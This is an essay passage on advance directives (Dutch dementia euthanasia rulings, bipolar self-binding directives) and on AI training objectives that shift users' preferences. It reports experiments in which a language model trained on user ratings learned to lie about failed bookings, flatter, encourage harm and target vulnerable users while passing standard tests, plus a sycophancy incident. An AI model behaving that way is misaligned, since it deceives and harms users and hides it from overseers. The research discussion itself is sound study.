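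The law often upholds a person's earlier refusal of treatment. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid advance refusal that applies to the situation binds doctors. If it covers life-saving treatment, the person must have made it in writing, signed it before a witness and stated that it applies even if her life is at risk. It stops being valid if she has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, so people could disagree about whether Margo's daily activities meet that test. Dutch doctors must also follow a competent person's written refusal unless they have good reason to depart from it. Neither jurisdiction lets a directive compel a doctor to end a patient's life.

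### The Dutch case of 2016

In the Netherlands, a doctor may choose to act on a written request for euthanasia. Since 2002, doctors who end a patient's life at her request have been exempt from punishment if they meet certain conditions, including that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A written request can replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express her will, and the other conditions then apply with "the necessary changes". It was not entirely clear what that meant for dementia until a case reached the Supreme Court.

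*Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) describes a woman who was traumatised by her mother's many years in a nursing home with dementia. Shortly after her own diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, the woman wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband and was "still somewhat competent". About two and a half years later, she changed this to a request for euthanasia "when I consider the time right". She told her family several times that she wanted to die, each time adding "but not now".

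When she moved into a nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician there to act on the document. She missed him and was often distressed, although one doctor found her cheerful. The geriatrician asked her more than once whether she wanted to die, and she answered that it was not that bad yet. After consulting two independent doctors, the geriatrician ended the woman's life in April 2016, when she was 74. The doctor first secretly put a sedative in her coffee. The woman drew back when the doctor inserted the drip, then woke during the injection and tried to sit up. Her family held her down while the doctor finished.

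Five bodies gave rulings on the case:

| Body | Decision |
|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | The request was unclear, and the doctor should have stopped when the patient resisted |
| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand |
| Central disciplinary board | Reprimand reduced to a warning |
| District Court in The Hague | The doctor had acted with due care and was not punishable |
| Supreme Court, April 2020 | District Court upheld, warning quashed |

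They disagreed mainly about the words "when I consider the time right". If the woman meant that she would name the day herself, she had left the decision to her later self, who kept saying "not now". The District Court rejected this reading because it would have made the document pointless, a mere notice that she might make a request later, when she could no longer do so. The court also held that the doctor did not have to ask her whether she still wanted to die, since a patient who can't form a view about euthanasia can't confirm one.

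The court was probably right that she had intended more than an announcement. But she changed the document deliberately, and nobody found out why. A person can want a say in when she dies without realising that she may lose the ability to decide.

In its criminal ruling, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that doctors may follow a written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia if she specifically asked for it in that situation. They may interpret the request in light of what else they know about her intentions. They should not follow it if her behaviour or words imply that her condition is not the one she had in mind. She must also be suffering unbearably, and dementia alone can sometimes cause such suffering. Doctors should normally consult two independent colleagues rather than one, and they may give a sedative beforehand if the patient is likely to behave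 unpredictably. According to Buijsen, the court added that once a patient can no longer form a will about the matter, what she says does not automatically withdraw her request.

This falls well short of Dworkin's view. A patient as content as Margo would not qualify for euthanasia under the ruling, whatever she had written, because she isn't suffering unbearably. The earlier self can authorise her death, but only if her later condition is bad for her then. (Refusing antibiotics is a different matter in law, as it is for many people in morality.)

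Buijsen criticises the Supreme Court for relying on old parliamentary debates and ignoring fundamental rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects a person's choice about how and when to die, but it also requires states to protect vulnerable people who cannot decide freely and with full understanding. He accepts that the court's interpretation of the Dutch law may be the best one, but thinks the court failed to show this.

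In November 2020 the review committees (RTE, from their Dutch initials) relaxed their guidance to match the ruling, according to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020). In RTE's *Judgment 2020-118* (2020), a committee applied this standard to a family doctor who had relied on a directive and found that the doctor had acted with due care.

Dutch doctors have rarely acted on a written directive for euthanasia in dementia. From 2012 to 2019, 14 of 947 reported cases of euthanasia involving dementia relied on one (about 1.5 per cent). In 2024, 6 of 427 did, according to questions recorded by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. NL Times' *Euthanasia for patients with dementia nearly triples since 2020* gives a total of 499 for 2025, and all but seven of those patients were still competent to ask. The total has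 risen sharply, but the share based on directives has hardly changed. NL Times describes one man with Alzheimer's disease who chose to die before he lost the legal capacity to ask. People who don't expect a doctor to act on their directive may give up good months to make the decision themselves.

### Asking in advance for treatment one will refuse

Bipolar disorder raises the problem in a different form because its episodes usually end. Suppose a patient, Leila, has had three manic episodes. Each time, she stopped sleeping, felt wonderful, spent most of her savings and told everyone she had never been saner. Each time, she recovered and was horrified. While well, she writes that if she sleeps less than three hours a night for three nights and starts making large purchases, her psychiatrist should admit her to hospital and treat her, even if she objects.

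This is a *self-binding directive*, sometimes called a Ulysses contract after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Leila is asking doctors to override her, while an ordinary advance refusal only stops them from treating a patient, so her directive requires more trust in whoever decides that its conditions have been met.

*Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder* (2021), by Tania Gergel and colleagues, reports a survey of people in the United Kingdom about these directives. Of 932 people who said they had bipolar disorder, 565 explained their views in their own words. Among these, 463 (82 per cent) were in favour, 37 (7 per cent) were ambivalent and 65 (12 per cent) were against. Most supporters (411) gave as their main reason that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. Ambivalent people worried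 mostly about practical matters, such as how to write the document and whether anyone would carry it out properly. Opponents shared those worries, and some also said their thinking when unwell was valid or thought the practice could violate human rights.

The participants were volunteers who reported their own diagnoses, and most were women and white British, so the 82 per cent may not hold for everyone with the disorder. Even if we count everyone who wrote nothing as an opponent, though, about half of the full sample was in favour. Agreeing with the idea is also different from signing a document and then living through its use. Majority support doesn't answer the objection of opponents who trust their thinking during episodes. Someone may do things in a mild episode that she still values afterwards, and a directive that took effect at the first bad night could prevent them.

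There is little evidence about what happens when people use self-binding directives. A French randomised trial by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) tested a related practice with 394 people who had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder and had recently been in hospital against their will. Peer workers, who had themselves experienced mental illness, helped half of them write psychiatric advance directives. Over the next year, 27 per cent of that group had another compulsory admission, compared with 40 per cent of the control group. The difference is large, but the trial tested planning and support, not whether binding people to treatment they later refuse does them good. Interviews with Dutch patients and professionals suggest that self-binding can bring earlier help and a greater sense of control, though the interviewees also described practical obstacles to using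 the documents.

The Netherlands provides for these documents in its Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act, in force since 2020. A person of 16 or over who can judge her own interests in the matter writes the declaration with the clinician responsible for her care. They specify the circumstances in which she should receive compulsory care and what that care should be. A court has to authorise the care, and its aim must be to prevent serious harm. This can include financial harm, so Leila's savings could count.

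England and Wales have no equivalent. An adult there can refuse treatment in advance but can't authorise her own later detention, so doctors may detain Leila only if she meets the ordinary criteria at the time. The Mental Health Act 2025, which the government planned to bring into force in stages over several years, provides for *advance choice documents*, in which people record their wishes about future mental health care. Clinicians will have to consider these, but a request for early admission will not replace the legal grounds for detention. The Act also makes those grounds stricter by requiring a risk of serious harm. This protects people who don't want treatment, but it may delay help for someone like Leila, who wants doctors to act before the harm becomes serious.

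### The difference that recovery makes

Leila can reread her directive when she is well. If her psychiatrist acted too early, she can raise the threshold, and if the hospital made things worse, she can revoke the directive. After three episodes, she knows a good deal about both states of mind. Margo had never had dementia when she signed, and she won't recover to say whether she was right about it.

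Two of Dworkin's cases count against the argument that Leila's directive should prevail because she will be grateful for it. In the first, a Jehovah's Witness has formally refused blood transfusions, but an accident leaves him both needing one and deranged, and he demands it. His doctors are confident that he will recover his senses if he gets the transfusion, and will then be appalled. Dworkin thinks they should withhold it. Now suppose the man is in his right mind and pleads for blood because he finds that he wants to live. The doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. The predicted regret is the same in both cases, but only in the second is the man competent when he asks.

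If that is right, Leila's directive has authority because she was competent when she wrote it and lost the relevant ability during the episode. Her later approval isn't the source of that authority, but it helps to confirm both facts. She held the same view before the episode, so the treatment restored an opinion she already had. This weakens the objection that the treatment produced her approval, as the forced adoption produced the father's. The objection would be much stronger if she had come to approve of hospital only after a month in it.

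Dworkin uses the Witness's case to support following directives in permanent dementia, since in both cases the person was competent when they made their wishes known. This overlooks what happens to the person afterwards. If doctors give the Witness blood, he has to live for years with something he considers worse than death. If they give Margo antibiotics, she goes back to her painting and will never suffer from knowing that they overrode her wishes, though her earlier self may still have been wronged.

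Following a mistaken directive would also do more harm in Margo's case than in Leila's. Leila might lose some weeks to hospital and her trust in her doctors. Those are serious losses, but she could still change the arrangement afterwards, whereas Margo would be dead. That is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before letting Margo die than before treating Leila, even if both women were equally competent when they signed.

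## Objectives for AI systems that change the people they serve

While she was well, Leila decided which of her states of mind should guide her doctors. A company that trains an AI assistant on users' reactions makes a similar decision for all of those users, often without noticing. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food, and the assistant can follow either her earlier request or her new one.

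So far, the assistant is in the same position as a friend who has promised to hide the biscuits. But suppose the company has trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, she stops worrying, and she ends up sincerely content with a bad diet. The company meant her ratings to measure how well the assistant served her, but they can't do that reliably if the assistant can also raise them by changing Alice.

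Every rating is made in some state of mind, and if a developer doesn't choose which one, the method of collecting ratings determines it. Clicks reflect the user's state at the moment of each click, while a rating requested at the end of a conversation reflects the state the conversation has left her in.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts. "Reward" here means the number that training increases.

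| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Why it appeals | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | She is the one living through that step | Favours making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Later changes of mind can't raise the score | Can hold her to old values, or change her anyway |
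| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the system | Leaves room for ordinary growth | Gives up on improving her values beyond that, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, using only policies that leave her natural development unchanged | Excludes influence altogether | Often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her current one, for the next step only | Gives no credit for long-term schemes | Some influence pays at once, and the system can do less |
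| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer picks | Uses the best available judge | The designer may pick badly, and serving that judge can still change her |
| Unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | Every state of mind she could reach | No self does worse, by its own scores, than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Some existing training methods resemble the first three objectives. Training a recommender system on clicks over a long period is close to using the real-time reward objective, which favoured converting Bob to conspiracy theories once the process lasted three steps.

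Final reward is worse for Bob, because it favours converting him even if the process lasts only one step. Influence then scores 100, because the conspiracy theorist he has become does the scoring, and inaction scores 10. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to the usual way of training chatbots, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare finished answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If an answer wins by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding something, training still reinforces it.

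The resemblance is loose because raters often judge conversations that other people had, and a developer usually pools the ratings of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues can match a training method to one objective only by assuming, among other things, that the system's record of a person reveals her state of mind. When that assumption fails, the learned reward is an unplanned mix of judgments made in different states of mind.

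Initial reward looks safer, because a system gets no credit for satisfying values that it has created. A developer could approximate it by learning a user's preferences once and then training the system to satisfy them. But a therapy chatbot trained this way would encourage unhealthy patterns of thought in a user who endorsed them at the start, even if he would soon have begun to question them himself. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the policy that earns the most reward keeps him one, and pulls him back if he recovers. Learning his preferences again every month may not help, since each time he would ask for more of the same.

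A thought experiment by Carroll and colleagues, set in a cooking video game, shows how real-time and initial reward can favor opposite actions. A robot helps a human player make soups, which each need three onions and one plate. Besides the score, the player gets enjoyment θ from delivering an onion and 1 − θ from delivering a plate. Doing a job makes the player like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate halves θ.

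A player who cares only about plates gets 1 point of enjoyment from each soup, and one who cares only about onions gets 3. Under real-time reward, the robot should therefore block the plates until a plate-lover gives up and starts carrying onions. Under initial reward, it should stop the same player from delivering any onions, even when a delivery would improve the team's score. One onion would raise θ from 0 to ½, and the player would then spend more time on a job they didn't originally care about.

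### The man who longed to be a poet

An AI system that optimizes initial reward, which judges outcomes by the person's original preferences, can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet.

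In their model, Derek rates each step of life as a poet at −10 once he is living it. Suppose, with invented figures, that while he still longs for that life he rates each year of it at 10, and that both Dereks rate a year without poetry at 0. Suppose also that if the assistant stops encouraging him, he drops poetry and his longing returns. Over ten years, the totals are:

| What the assistant does | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
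|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourages him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages him every year | 100 | −80 | −100 |
| Encourages him for nine years, then stops | 90 | −70 | 90 |

Initial reward favours encouraging Derek for all ten years. It judges outcomes only by the preferences he has while he is longing, so the assistant gets no credit for making him averse to poetry. His aversion is a side effect of the life he asked for.

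Under final reward, the best plan makes him a poet for nine miserable years and then lets him stop, so that his longing returns in time for him to approve of the whole period. Natural shifts reward doesn't help him either. If left alone, he would have gone on longing to be a poet, so his life is evaluated by the same desire as under initial reward.

Carroll and colleagues mark this use of encouragement as undesirable, and most people would probably agree about the later years. The first year is less clear. Derek said that he wanted to write whether or not it made him happy, so a friend might reasonably help him begin. If he asked to stop in the fifth year, a friend would presumably listen, but an assistant that followed initial reward would give his request no weight.

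### Influence and the planning horizon

Derek's assistant influences him only in comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use inaction as the comparison. A person's states of mind would develop in a certain way, with certain probabilities, if the system did nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every best policy under it leads to a different development:

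P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | best policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction).

The definition covers side effects as well as influence that earns reward. Some earlier work counted only influence that a system could use to raise its own score, assuming that accidental influence is usually more benign. Derek's case supports the broader definition, because he would be just as miserable if the system had made him so by accident.

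Inaction is often hard to define. A therapy chatbot can stay silent, but a news feed has to put something at the top. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

Some researchers have suggested limiting influence by shortening the *horizon*, the number of steps over which a system adds up reward. A system that counts only the next step's reward gets no credit for influence that takes twenty steps to work. A short horizon also excludes influence that at first loses more reward than it soon regains, as in Bob's case.

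Lengthening the horizon has the opposite effect, and Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward. Suppose a person has two possible states of mind, the system can move her from the first to the second, she can't go back, and the process involves no chance. Suppose also that some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy could earn without it. Then for a long enough horizon, every best policy changes her, because a gain that recurs at every step eventually outweighs any fixed loss. If the change loses 1,000 points and then gains 1 point a step, the gain makes up for the loss after 1,000 steps.

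But a system with a short horizon can also miss the harm its influence does later. Suppose a trusting reader gives 2 points for an ordinary story and 3 for clickbait, but clickbait erodes her trust, so she then gives only 1 point for an ordinary story (these figures are invented). A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait followed by a story earns 4 points and a story followed by clickbait earns 5, so the system should begin with the story. It still ends with clickbait, because it doesn't count any later steps that the loss of trust would affect. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

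In some cases, influence scores higher than inaction only over medium-length horizons. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 at the third, and the reward falls by 1 at each step after that.

| Steps | Inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

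A developer who knew these figures could avoid the influence by having the system plan fewer than 6 or more than 15 steps ahead. But a real system can influence people in many ways, and each may increase its reward over a different range of horizons. For example, a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also give the system an incentive to make its users addicted.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. YouTube's recommender in 2016 picked one video at a time, but it chose each by predicting how long the viewer would go on watching in that session, including after the video ended. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the company repeatedly retrains the predictor on the latest version's results, the system gradually approaches the best long-term policy. Their argument requires accurate predictions and stable conditions, which real platforms may not have.

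### Giving every self a veto

The last objective allows a system to influence people, but only if all their possible selves agree that it is an improvement. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every state of mind θ that the person could reach,

expected total by R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total by R_θ under inaction.

Inaction always passes the first condition, so Carroll and colleagues add a second, *Pareto efficiency*. The system must rule out any passing policy if another passing policy scores higher for at least one self and no lower for the others, then choose from those that remain. Each self compares only its own totals, so the selves don't need a common scale.

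The rule works well for Taylor, the would-be cook or teacher. All three selves rank staying stuck last, so the system may encourage either career. Unlike Pettigrew's test of approval before and after a nudge, the rule also depends on the preferences of selves that would exist only if the system acted differently.

For Bob, however, the rule permits only inaction. Natural Bob scores each step of influence 110 points below a step of inaction, so he vetoes any plan that includes influence. For the same reason, Diana's trainer can't nudge her off the sofa, and a reading tutor would have to leave alone a boy who now hates his lessons. Each additional state of mind a person could reach adds another possible veto, even if that state isn't sensible. A system that could change people in more ways therefore faces more possible vetoes, so the rule tends to be strictest for the systems that could help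 people change most.

Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback and suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. This advice is reasonable for Bob's feed but less convincing for the tutor, because doing nothing also harms people, and the rule offers them no remedy if even one possible self is content with things as they are.

The rule can also permit harmful plans, because a veto protects people only from harms that the scores can measure. One example is the plan to make Charlie anxious about dehydration. Original Charlie votes for it because he can score only the extra water. Anxious Charlie is unhappy, but he would be unhappier if he drank less, so he votes for it too.

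### What the experiments found

Each of these cases shows that an objective can recommend something objectionable, and so isn't safe everywhere, but none of them shows how often real systems behave that way. Two simulations come closer to providing that evidence.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation of people using a recommender. We can picture each user's taste as a compass direction that starts near 130°. At each step the user picks an item, and their taste may then shift towards whatever they expect to find more rewarding. The researchers made users more predictable near 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. They compared a short-sighted recommender, a long-term one, and a long-term one also trained to suit both the user's initial tastes and the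 tastes the user would have developed by seeing random items. The random items stood in for having no recommender.

Each row of the table uses a different set of tastes to score the items that users chose. The figures are totals averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Tastes used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with extra training goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
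| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender performed best when judged by users' tastes at the time, and worst by the other two standards. It had changed users' tastes and then satisfied the new ones. The extra training goals corrected most of this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which a company might consider a significant loss.

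The result shows that the incentive can operate in a working system, but the researchers had designed the environment so that it would. They also judged the third recommender by the standards they had trained it on, so its success there is unsurprising. A model trained only on records of what users saw and chose could predict how their tastes would shift under a new recommender, which is a more useful finding for developers. If that worked with real people, a company could estimate a recommender's effect before releasing it. But real tastes depend on much more than a feed, and the method assumes that the company roughly knows how tastes produce choices.

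In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down user ratings. Other language models played the users. The roughly 128,000 opening situations fell into four groups, in which users sought therapy, booked travel and other tickets, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions.

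Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When the booking tool failed, it told users their booking had gone through. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme, and left out the dangers when users asked whether to try something harmful.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users willing to reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, because the tests included few people like those it had learned to target.

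The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations with a second language model worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying to trying to talk users out of their trips, which the filter often missed.

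Williams and colleagues had no real users, and they call the feedback in the harmful-advice setting unrealistic. They optimised over only one or two steps of conversation. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. The models were small even for 2024, although the same behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The model mostly learned to exploit preferences and ignorance that users already had. A traveller who believes a false confirmation has been deceived, but she still wants to travel, so asking her again at the airport would reveal the problem. Asking again would not reveal a problem like Alice's, because she has come to approve. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that user approval is a poor training signal, but weaker evidence that training on it changes what people want.

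### Since 2024

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well on the company's usual tests, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it.

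Several things changed at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It does support the warning that a model can please its users and pass its tests while getting worse. Like the simulations, it provides little evidence about whether people's values changed. The chatbot experiment on moral judgements found shifts that lasted two weeks, but the researchers had set out to produce them. To find out whether training on approval causes such shifts by itself, researchers would have to follow real users of systems trained with and without it, and ask them about more than their satisfaction.

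*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one person to a population. An assistant that personalises its answers targets a user's current preferences, but values also change across generations and when circumstances shift abruptly. The paper models how the strength of alignment interacts with these changes, the structure of social networks and the differences among people. Effects on the population matter because a system that has little effect on any one user may still slow or redirect a change that spreads from person to person.

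### Other targets

If satisfying people's preferences is a bad goal, developers might choose another. In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who works on AI, distinguished six possible goals: following people's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if informed, their interests or well-being, and values. The first three don't solve Alice's problem, since her instructions, intentions and choices all change along with her.

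Informed preferences look more promising. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI system should follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. That would let a developer disregard a preference based on a lie. But such a person is as hard to consult as Firth's ideal observer. Who people wish to be also depends on their standpoint. Marta and the woman the manipulator wants her to become might each say sincerely who she wishes to be, yet give completely different answers.

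A system that aims at Alice's well-being doesn't take her contentment as proof that she is doing well. It could consider her blood pressure as well as her mood. But somebody then has to decide what is good for her, and a company that profits from her attention is poorly placed to do that. Even a disinterested designer would have trouble deciding what is good for Derek, whose ambition explicitly wasn't about being happy.

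Kanwal and Tran would limit a system's influence as well as choose a better goal for it. They would restrict how far and how fast it may shift someone's preferences from a baseline, which is how those preferences would have developed under some reference policy. In an invented example, a teenager's interest in religion stands at 0.8 and would fall to 0.5 within a year under the reference policy. A system that kept it at 0.8 would have influenced her by 0.3, even though her interest hadn't changed.

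That seems right, because preventing a change is also a way of shaping someone. But it makes the choice of baseline decisive. If the baseline is life with today's feeds and chatbots, their influence counts as normal, but nobody may know what life without them would look like. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a suitable baseline depends on culture and on the person's stage of development.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues make a more radical proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on, rather than serve one person's preferences. We already judge human helpers partly in this way. A teacher may press a reluctant child to read but a waiter may not, and neither needs a formula for weighing the child's present self against his later one. Such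 standards could explain why Diana's trainer may nudge her but a news feed may not nudge Bob.

However, people can agree on bad standards. If Marta's manipulator were her husband, a community that expects wives to defer to their husbands could approve an assistant that helps him manipulate her. Marta might approve of it too by the time anyone asked her. The people who negotiate the standards will also have been using the systems for years, so the systems may have influenced what they agree to.
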